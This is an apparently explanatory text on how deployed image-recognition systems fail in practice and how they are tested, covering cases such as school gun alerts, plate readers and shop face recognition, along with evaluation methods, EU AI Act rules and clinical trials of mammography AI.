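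A successful appeal does not always mean the software made an error. McArthur (2026), in *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny*, describes a driver who was fined after a passenger slipped his seatbelt under his arm during the trip. A magistrate dismissed the fine, although the camera seems to have recorded the belt correctly. An operator would get a better estimate of the error rate by having independent reviewers check a random sample of fines than by counting successful appeals.

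### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside his school in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting with friends for a ride home. Omnilert's software, which searches footage from school cameras for guns, flagged an object in his hand. The software gave a 90% probability that the object was a gun, according to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image and forwarded it.

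The district gives the rest of the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's alert reaches the district |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
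| 7:23 | The first officer arrives |

Allen said that the officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag.

The district's reviewers had caught the error within two minutes, but the system had also sent the unreviewed alert to people who had no part in that decision. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that 15 people received it, 10 of them in the police department. The state's inspector general for education found that anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The principal noticed the message only after police had cleared the grounds. If the system had alerted principals only after the reviewers confirmed a threat, the error would probably not have gone beyond the reviewers.

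Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and passing it on for human review. The district said it had retrained its administrators and would adopt the inspector general's recommendations, which included reconsidering how many people receive alerts. In November 2026, Allen and three other students sued the company, the county and several officials. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students want a court to bar the district from using such software until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

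The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of alerts in the district were false. According to Matthews, the inspector general found only that fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district required a call to the police. Some of the others involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. Omnilert's staff had already filtered out 96% of what the software flagged. So for every 10,000 flags, about 400 would reach the district, and fewer than four would require a call to the police.

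Guns in schools are so rare that most alerts will be false. That may be acceptable if a trained reviewer spends two minutes on each alert, but not if armed officers respond before anyone has checked. A stricter threshold could miss more guns, and a student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025 is already suing Omnilert over a missed gun. The claims have not been proved. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, cites another district whose detection system identified six real firearms.

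The inspector general found no racial bias, and The Banner reports that the software analyzes moving objects, not race or gender. The software's not using race is a weak reason to rule out bias, because face recognition software can produce more false matches for some groups without data on anyone's race. A better test would compare the rates of false alerts for Black and white students. Allen's grandfather, who believes race played a part, asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

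### Misread number plates

Plate readers alert police when a passing car appears to be on a list of wanted vehicles. *In one California town, Flock misread license plates* (Mark, 2026) reports that the company Flock Safety sent 1,427 such alerts to police in Roseville, California, in 2023 and 2024, and that 71% involved misread plates.

Flock says that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions. If a camera reads 96% of characters correctly and the errors are independent, it reads all seven characters of a plate correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96^7). Since very few cars are stolen, misread plates that match a list of stolen cars can outnumber the genuine matches. An officer can catch most of these errors by comparing the photo with the listed plate before stopping the car.

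### Shop watchlists

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft or other wrongdoing. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, told them to leave or called the police, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

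Rite Aid had put tens of thousands of people on its face recognition watchlist, often using poor photos from security cameras or phones. In one five-day period, a single entry set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so counting the alerts per entry would have exposed the fault. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops, but it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

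In a newer British case, face recognition correctly matched a customer to a watchlist entry that was itself a mistake. BBC News reported in 2025 that two Home Bargains shops in the Manchester area had made Danielle Horan leave. Facewatch, which runs face recognition for retailers, had her on a watchlist because a shop had accused her of stealing toilet rolls that she had paid for. A more accurate algorithm would not have prevented the error. Facewatch acknowledged her distress and said that the retailer had given its staff more training.

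### Face checks and age estimates

Some apps lock out users who fail a face check. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxford, lost access to Uber Eats in 2021 after the company told him it had found "continued mismatches" between his selfies and his stored photo. He sued for discrimination and received a settlement in 2024. Uber said that its checks included human review and that face verification was not the reason he lost access, and the settlement did not resolve that dispute.

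Age checks refuse people based on an estimate of their age. In a 2024 test by NIST, the best algorithm's estimates for visa photos were wrong by an average of 3.1 years, compared with 4.3 years for the best in 2014. The table shows how many people a website would refuse if the errors averaged 3.1 years and followed a bell curve.

| True age | Refused if the estimate must be at least 18 | Refused if it must be at least 25 |
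|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 30% | 90% |
| 25 | 4% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 10% |

The lower threshold admits 40% of 17-year-olds, and the higher one refuses most young adults. A website can use the higher threshold fairly only if the adults it refuses have another way to prove their age. That usually means an identity document, which some people lack and others do not want to give to a website. NIST also found that the errors were almost always larger for women.

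Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to keep out children under 16. The following month, its online safety regulator said that platforms had restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Platforms can use evidence other than faces, and the number of mistakes is unknown, but if 1% of the restrictions were wrong, about 47,000 accounts would have been restricted by mistake.

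### What a person needs to contest a decision

Contestability is the ability of someone affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reversed if it is wrong. A formal right to appeal does not provide this if the person cannot use it. The Queensland Audit Office lists contestability among Australia's principles for the ethical use of AI.

To dispute a decision, a person must first know that it was made and that software contributed to it. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Rite Aid did not tell customers about its face recognition and discouraged employees from mentioning it. A customer whom staff followed around a shop could not have known what to dispute.

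The person also needs to see the image. In September 2025 a police sergeant in Colorado gave Chrisanna Elser a summons for stealing a package, after Flock's cameras recorded her truck near the theft. He told her the case was "a lock" but would not show her his proof (Torpey, 2026, *Colorado Woman Sues Flock After Cameras Used in False Package-Theft Accusation*). The camera may well have read her plate correctly. The mistake was to infer that someone who drove through the area was the thief, and Elser could have answered the accusation more easily if she had known what the evidence was.

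People affected by a mistaken decision must be able to reach someone with the power to reverse it. A New York driver named Han made little progress in court against his mistaken bus-lane tickets. He received letters of apology after a television station covered his story, OPB reports.

Under Queensland law, a photo from a certified camera is evidence of what it depicts. If it depicts a passenger without a seatbelt, the law presumes that the passenger was not wearing one, according to the Queensland Council for Civil Liberties' *Camera Detected Enforcement for Seatbelt Offences*. Some rule of this kind is reasonable, since the state could hardly produce a witness for each of 114,000 fines. But it is hard to justify when the photo is too poor to show the belt, because the driver would have to disprove something the state has not shown, and few drivers can prove months later how a passenger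 wore a seatbelt.

### When many organisations use one model

A person refused by one company can usually try another, but this helps less if both use the same model. Suppose a million people apply to three companies, and each company wrongly refuses 5% of them. If the companies' errors are independent, about 125 people will be wrongly refused by all three. If the companies share a model that gives the same answer each time, 50,000 people will be. The companies make 150,000 wrong refusals in both cases, but the shared model concentrates them on people who are left with no other company to try.

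Using different models only partly solves this. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared commercial systems for tasks including recognising facial expressions. All the systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, most of the improvement was on inputs that another system already handled correctly. The study measured errors on test collections, so it does not show how many people were refused jobs or services everywhere they applied.

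Shared data, like a shared model, can repeat one error in several places. Both shops that removed Horan acted on the same false accusation, so the second removal did not require a second mistake by the software.

The counter-argument is that a shared model is easier to correct than the separate habits of many people. Thousands of traffic wardens may each misjudge a parking rule differently, and nobody can retrain them all overnight or find every ticket they got wrong. In New York, by contrast, the MTA could identify 3,800 mistaken violations and reverse them all. A regulator can also test one model more thoroughly than it can test thousands of clerks.

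This advantage depends on somebody discovering the fault and having a reason to fix it. A bug that produces 800 tickets on two bus routes leaves a visible pattern, but when a face check repeatedly fails one courier, each company he tries may see only a single unlucky user. Even a quick correction will not restore the income he lost. Companies that share a model can reduce this risk by offering an alternative to it, such as a staff member who can check an identity document and override the refusal.

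## Tests run before a model is used

When thousands of cameras or clinics use the same model, its developer or a regulator can look for faults once, before anyone relies on it. No single test finds every kind of failure. Developers usually start with tests on stored images, which need few resources, and then move on to tests that imitate real use more closely.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
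|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark | Errors on images from the same source as the training data | Shortcuts, and errors on images from other sources |
| External validation | Accuracy lost at new places | Failures at places nobody tested |
| Results by subgroup | High error rates in groups that somebody has labelled | Weak groups without a label |
| Stress test | Sensitivity to blur, noise or artificial weather | Real conditions that the alterations imitate badly |
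| Shortcut test | Errors that depend on a suspected cue | Cues that nobody suspects |
| Automated search for weak subgroups | Clusters of errors without a label | The reason for the errors |
| Metamorphic test | Answers that change when they should not | Answers that are wrong both times |
| Simulated driving | Bad decisions in rare or dangerous situations | Situations nobody simulated, and objects that real sensors miss |

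A model can score extremely well on a held-out benchmark while getting worse at its real task. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained small networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Every training picture had a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the answer. In many runs, accuracy on pictures with and without the pixel rose together at first, then a lasting gap opened.

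Monin also tried to predict the gap from signals such as the network's confidence during training. The predictions were right 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only 58% of the time on another type of network. Such signals cannot yet replace testing on images from elsewhere.

### How NIST tests face recognition

A test on outside images is most convincing when the developer has never seen them. NIST evaluates face recognition software this way, and was already doing so in 2006. Its present programme accepts new software all year round. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) describe the procedure in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*.

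1. The developer sends NIST a finished program. NIST supplies no training images and forbids the program to adapt to the test images, because customers nearly always use such software as delivered.
2. NIST runs the program on a few validation images and checks that the outputs are identical to the developer's own. This only confirms that the software works properly on NIST's computers.
3. NIST measures the program's speed and then runs the full test on the sealed images. The program may not contact any outside server. If it tries, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.
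4. NIST publishes the error rates next to those of other developers' programs.

NIST records each program's outputs without examining how the program works, so companies can take part without revealing trade secrets, but the results do not show why a program fails. Developers may submit a new version only once every four months. Without that limit, they could submit dozens of slightly different versions and keep whichever happened to score best on the sealed images.

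Similarity scores from different face recognition products have different scales, so NIST compares the products at the same false match rate. Suppose it has a million pairs of photos of different people and wants a rate of 0.00003. It sorts the million scores and sets the threshold so that only the 30 highest reach it. Then it counts how many pairs of photos of the same person score below that threshold. Each product gets its own threshold, but all have the same false match rate, so buyers can rank them by the share of true matches they miss.

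The choice of photos affects both the false match rate and the missed match rate. In its demographic tables, NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits. For missed matches, it compares portraits with medium-quality airport entry photos and uses a stricter threshold, set for a false match rate of 0.00001.

An algorithm set to one overall false match rate can have different rates for different groups. Grother reports results for one algorithm set to a nominal false match rate of one in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate ranged from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on the men's region of birth.

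The programme has run long enough to show which developers are improving. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports new entrants and half a dozen returning companies in a 2026 edition. However, the main results pages list only each developer's two most recent algorithms, and a police force may still be using a much older one. Grother calls the use of legacy algorithms a risk and advises customers to require regular updates in their contracts.

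NIST does not certify products, and its participation agreement obliges companies that quote their results to add that these "do not constitute an endorsement". One reason for caution is that the tests leave out the customer's cameras, threshold and staff. Even on NIST's own images, some searches needed a person to decide, because in at least 5% of images the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones (NIST, 2019).

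### Looking for weak groups

Testing several products on the same people makes differences between groups easier to interpret. The National Physical Laboratory tested Corsight's software with the same method and images as in a 2023 test of NEC's software, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*. If one product has a larger gap between groups than the other, the choice of volunteers is unlikely to be the reason.

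Software that searches for weak groups without labels, as in the collapsed-lung study, can raise false alarms. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of images, and the software checks 1,000 groups of 50 images each. Even if every group is equally easy for the model, about a dozen will contain seven or more errors by chance, an error rate of at least 14%. Developers should therefore confirm a suspected weakness on new images before trying to fix it.

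After tests confirm that a model does poorly on a group of images, someone still has to find out why. Achara and colleagues point out that the errors could come from one shortcut, from several, or from a lack of visible evidence for the right answer. A radiologist who looks through the images may recognise the cause, as happened with the chest drains.

### Altering the images

A stress test takes images whose correct labels are known and makes them harder to recognize. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a widely used set of such images, made by altering ImageNet's test photos in 15 ways, including blur, noise, snow and fog, each at five strengths. A standard network classified about 76% of the original photos correctly, but only about 39% of the altered ones.

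Developers can add artificial fog to images and increase it step by step to find the point at which a detector fails. But a model that works in artificial fog may not work in real fog. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 models on altered photos and on new, unaltered ones from other sources. Robustness to the artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to the natural ones. A carmaker whose software passes a test with artificial glare would still need to test it on footage of real sunsets.

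Metamorphic tests also alter images, but they don't need correct labels. The tester chooses a change that should not matter, applies it, and checks that the answer stays nearly the same:

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ tolerance

Here x is the image, T is the harmless change and f is the model. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to three networks that steered a car from camera images. The tests did not require the ideal steering angle for each picture, because if a network steered 2 degrees left on a clear road and 8 degrees right on the same road with artificial rain, at least one answer had to be wrong. They found thousands of such inconsistencies.

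Testers must decide which changes to a picture are harmless. A mirrored photo of a dog still shows a dog, but a mirrored chest X-ray shows the heart on the other side of the body, which would be a rare medical condition in a real patient. Testers must also decide how much the output may vary, since a careful driver might steer a little differently in rain. The test also misses any error that the network makes in both versions of a picture, such as driving straight towards a wall.

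### Testing whether a model uses a suspected shortcut

Networks often hold information that nobody trained them to extract. *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a toolkit combining several kinds of shortcut test, notes that other researchers can often recover sensitive attributes, such as a patient's sex, from the numbers inside a medical model. This does not prove that the model uses the attribute for its diagnosis. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a test that changes how much of the information a network holds and checks whether its errors change too.

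They applied it to age and to fluid around the lungs, using the NIH's chest X-rays.

1. They trained a network to detect the fluid.
2. They froze the network and trained a simple formula to estimate each patient's age from the numbers just before the final layer. The estimates were wrong by 11.9 years on average. Giving every patient the average age would have been wrong by 13.6 years, and a network trained specifically to estimate age was wrong by 6.4. So the fluid detector held some information about age, though far less than the images contained.
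3. They measured how strongly the network's sensitivity and false positive rate changed with the patient's age.
4. They trained new versions with a second output that estimated age, and varied how this output affected the training. A positive setting made the network store more information about age, and a negative one made it store less. With 25 settings and five random starts for each, they had 125 networks.
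5. They checked whether the networks that held more information about age also had error rates that differed more with age.

A clear relationship in the last step suggests that the network uses age as a shortcut. If the network contains age information but does not use it, adding or removing that information should have no consistent effect on how errors vary with age.

To see whether the test worked, Brown and colleagues repeated it after removing some patients from the training images to make age a more or less useful cue. A correlation of 1 in the last column would mean that networks holding more age information always had more unequal errors, and 0 would mean no relationship.

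| Training images | Average age difference between patients with and without fluid | AUC | Correlation between age information and unequal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.22 |
| Age made more useful | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.67 |
| Ages matched | about 0 | 0.883 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The test gave the strongest signal for the networks in which the researchers had planted the strongest shortcut. Those networks also had the highest AUC, so a developer who chose by benchmark score would have picked them.

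The amount of age information in a network was by itself a poor predictor of how much its performance varied with patient age. Among networks that could estimate age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by 1.6% per decade of patient age in those trained on matched ages and by 47% in those trained on the biased images.

In a second experiment, the test indicated that models for detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut. Some of the retrained networks were as accurate as the original and had more equal error rates. This result partly answers Achara and colleagues' criticism that such methods detect shortcuts but don't help developers remove them.

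Brown and colleagues also tested a model for skin conditions that missed acne more often in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than those without it, and the model encoded a lot of information about age, so a shortcut seemed likely. But the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the researchers concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause. Acne may look different in older people, for example, or the training set may have included too few of them.

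This conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the correlation for lung fluid with the original images was similar, at 0.22, but counted as evidence of a shortcut because its p-value was 0.016. Such similar correlations are weak grounds for opposite conclusions, so developers should look at the size of the effect as well as whether the result passes a cut-off. The test does not measure how many patients a shortcut harms. Developers can use it only if they already suspect an attribute, have records of it, and have enough patients in each group.

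### Worst-case tests

An attacker who wants to fool a model can look for the one alteration that works. An adversarial example is an image with a change, often too small for people to notice, that somebody has found by searching for a wrong answer. A worst-case test runs this kind of search and measures the result:

worst-case loss = the largest value of L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with |δ| ≤ ε

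In this formula, x is the image, y its correct label and f the model. L is the loss, which is high when the model is badly wrong. The change δ may brighten or darken each pixel by at most ε.

A simplified model shows why a tiny change can have a large effect. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each of the 12,544 pixels in a grey 112-by-112 image by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.01, so the model would appear very robust in a stress test with random noise. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total, the total moves by about 1.25, which is 112 times as much.

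Average accuracy doesn't measure whether a small change to an image can make a model fail, because it reflects the images the model is likely to meet, and the worst change almost never happens by chance. A model could be right on every ordinary photo and wrong on a slightly altered version of each one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) found something close to this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They tested networks on small colour photos and allowed each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by at most 8.

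| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photos | Accuracy after a worst-case search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial examples | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The network that scored better on ordinary photos was by far the easier to fool. Training on adversarial examples made the network much harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photos. The figures in the last column are upper limits, since a better search might find changes that this one missed.

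Commercial systems can be harder to fool than a single network. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on the sign recognition in production cars. Some attacks worked every time against one function but did not work on other cars, and overall success rates were much lower than academic tests had suggested. A likely reason is that many cars store a sign once they have detected it, so hiding the sign in some video frames is not enough. Tests on single images leave out this memory, which is part of the system around the network.

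Face recognition also has to withstand morphs, which blend pictures of two people so that both may match the result. According to Grother, software that examines a single photo can detect morphs made by programs it was trained on, but it does not generalise to new methods. Comparing the suspect photo with a live one of the traveller is more reliable, because the software can then check identity instead of looking for traces of editing.

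These tests matter most when someone could gain from fooling the system, so they are essential for passport gates. They would have done little to prevent the arrest of Robert Dillon, which began with a poor photo and involved no attack on the software.

### Simulated driving

Carmakers simulate situations that are too rare or dangerous to stage repeatedly on a road. The simplest simulations give the planning software a list of objects and their movements. More complete ones generate artificial camera images, so the software must also detect the objects.

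Simulation can greatly reduce the driving needed to measure a rare failure. Suppose a situation arises once every 100,000 miles, and the software handles 3,000 varied simulations of it without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate in that situation is probably below 0.1%, which means fewer than one such failure per 100 million miles. Showing this on the road would take about 300 million miles. The result holds only if the simulations resemble what happens on the road and the estimate of how often the situation arises is right.

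Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*. They then simulated the crashes with Waymo's software in place of one of the human drivers. In the 52 simulations where the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided every collision. In the 39 where it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe.

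This was a company's test of its own product, and a car that drives differently might get into crashes that no human driver had. But the large drop in injuries in Waymo's later road record supports the result. Still, whatever tests Waymo ran on its August 2025 release did not stop the fault behind the school-bus violations from reaching the road. A simulation also cannot expose a detection failure if it assumes perfect detection, as the Volvo simulation of the Tempe crash did.

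### How well test scores predict performance

In medicine, some models lose much more accuracy than others on images from new places. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on both internal and external images.

| Change on external images, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Share of algorithms |
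|---|---|
| Any decrease | 81% |
| Decrease of at least 0.05 | 49% |
| Decrease of at least 0.10 | 24% |

About half of the algorithms would have done slightly worse on external images by chance, even if those images were no harder, so the 81% overstates the problem a little. The 24% is more worrying, because a hospital cannot tell from the internal score whether it is buying one of those algorithms.

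Many products have reached the market without public evidence that would settle this. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries for 130 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective tests, which use data that hospitals had already collected. For 93, the summaries did not report testing at more than one site. The companies may have run tests that the summaries leave out, but hospitals can't take those tests into account without seeing the results.

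The tests were often small as well, with a median of 300 cases among the summaries that gave a number. If 30 of 300 patients have the disease and the device finds 27 of them, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. Dividing those 30 patients by age or sex would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison.

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) found peer-reviewed studies for only 36 of 100 AI products for radiology on the European market. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the count and found them for 114 of 173, or 66%. Most of these studies measure accuracy, but an accurate product can still work less well than expected in practice, as Google's eye model did in Thai clinics.

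### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many uses of biometrics, policing software and AI in medical devices. Developers must test these systems before selling them, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Article 9*. Setting the target first matters because a developer who has seen the results can usually find some measure on which the product looks good.

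The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults and, where appropriate, protect it against adversarial examples. The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. A single number would make little sense for both a tumour detector and a border gate, but without one, much depends on technical standards. Many of those standards were still unfinished in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary.

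The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rules on human oversight. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for wanted faces, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently accepted 20% of false matches, only 4% would get past both. The real benefit will be smaller, because a look-alike who misleads one reviewer will often mislead the other. National or EU law can also waive the second check as disproportionate for police and border control, where a false match can do the most harm.

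Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law postponed them. The new dates are in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for biometrics and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

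A private company's system already in use when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A shop could therefore install face recognition in 2027 and run it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. The exemption spares companies from redoing work on existing products but also gives them a reason to avoid improvements that might count as a significant change.

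For medical devices, the Act's requirements become part of the existing approval procedure. Where that procedure lets manufacturers assess their own products, they may do so only if they have followed recognised standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements.

The standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, sets out how to measure and report errors. It distinguishes three kinds of test, which use stored images, volunteers in a realistic setting, or the system in actual use. NIST's evaluation uses stored images, while the Corsight test, in which volunteers walked past street cameras, was closer to real use. A part of the standard published in 2024 covers differences between demographic groups. The standard sets no pass mark, so a vendor's statement that it followed the standard doesn't show buyers how well the product performed.

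Cars fall mostly outside the AI Act's direct requirements and have their own safety standards. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a failed chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate. The Tempe software had this second kind of problem, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Under UL 4600, the developer prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough for its intended use.

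United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping and applies in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, comes closer to setting a pass mark. For cases such as another car cutting in, its guidance describes a careful human driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes hard. The system should avoid any collision that this imaginary driver would avoid. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and can sell driving software without NHTSA's approval. The agency can investigate and seek a recall afterwards, as it has done with Tesla and Waymo.

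## Trials and monitoring in real use

Tests before release examine a model, but in use the model is only one part of a system that also includes cameras, other software, staff and their queue of work. When Google prepared a mammography model for breast screening in London, for example, the national screening software could not store the model's results automatically. It also required a reason for every recall, which the model did not provide. A test on stored images would not have revealed either problem.

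A hospital can limit the harm from such surprises by introducing a model in stages. It first runs the model without using its output in patient care, then tests it on local equipment and releases it to a few users. A randomised trial can show whether patients benefit. The hospital then monitors the model for as long as it is in use and withdraws it if necessary. Not every model goes through all these stages.

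### Running a model silently

In a silent trial, the model processes new cases as they arrive, but doctors do not see its outputs and treat patients as usual. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one in *The silent trial*. Their model used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys would need surgery. It had an AUC of 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50, no better than guessing, on 523 kidneys in the silent trial. At the chosen threshold, it predicted that all 523 would need surgery.

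The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training set and had more obstructed kidneys on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

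Google's breast cancer screening model would have recalled more women than the first human reader when it ran silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's recall rates were 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the reader. The developers had set the model's threshold using images from about seven years earlier. They raised it after about two weeks, and the model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier tests, so it still ranked the mammograms well.

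A silent trial cannot show whether doctors will trust the model too much or ignore it, because they never see its answers. The way these trials are run also varies widely. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review of silent trials found no clear guidelines for running them.

### Local tests and limited releases

An acceptance test checks a product on the buyer's own equipment before staff rely on it. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. The researchers ran one commercial model on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three kinds of machine. They tried a single threshold for all the machines, then a separate one for each.

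| Machine | Flagged, one threshold | Sensitivity, one threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the single threshold, the model missed about a third of the cancers on the Philips machine. According to an executive at the company that makes the model, most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A separate threshold helped, but the model still missed 8 of the 35 Philips cancers. With so few cancers, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The results may also slightly overstate the model's performance, because Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same mammograms they tested it on.

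Two hospitals with the same brand of machine may need separate tests. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 systems in the UK and found differences in image processing, dose and software version. Barati, Duan and colleagues, in *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, recommend that each hospital keep its own set of test images and repeat the test after every upgrade.

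The next stage is a limited release. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radiology department at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, has introduced 17 of its own algorithms. Engineers first check that each algorithm receives the right scans and runs fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then try it in their daily work. If it proves safe and useful, it usually becomes available to everyone at one site before other sites.

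### The MASAI trial

A limited release can expose faults, but it cannot easily show whether patients are better off, because patients and staff also change for other reasons. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning patients at random to receive the AI or not. The largest such trial of an imaging model is MASAI, which tested breast screening at four sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. They excluded 19 women from the analysis.

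The AI, a product called Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Radiologists made every decision about whom to recall.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. The false positives and interval cancers in the table are calculated from the published figures.

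| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer found) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. Among the women recalled, 30% had cancer with AI support and 26% without it.

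The main test of safety was the rate of interval cancers, which would rise if the AI saved work by missing more tumours. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The AI narrowly met the researchers' standard, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

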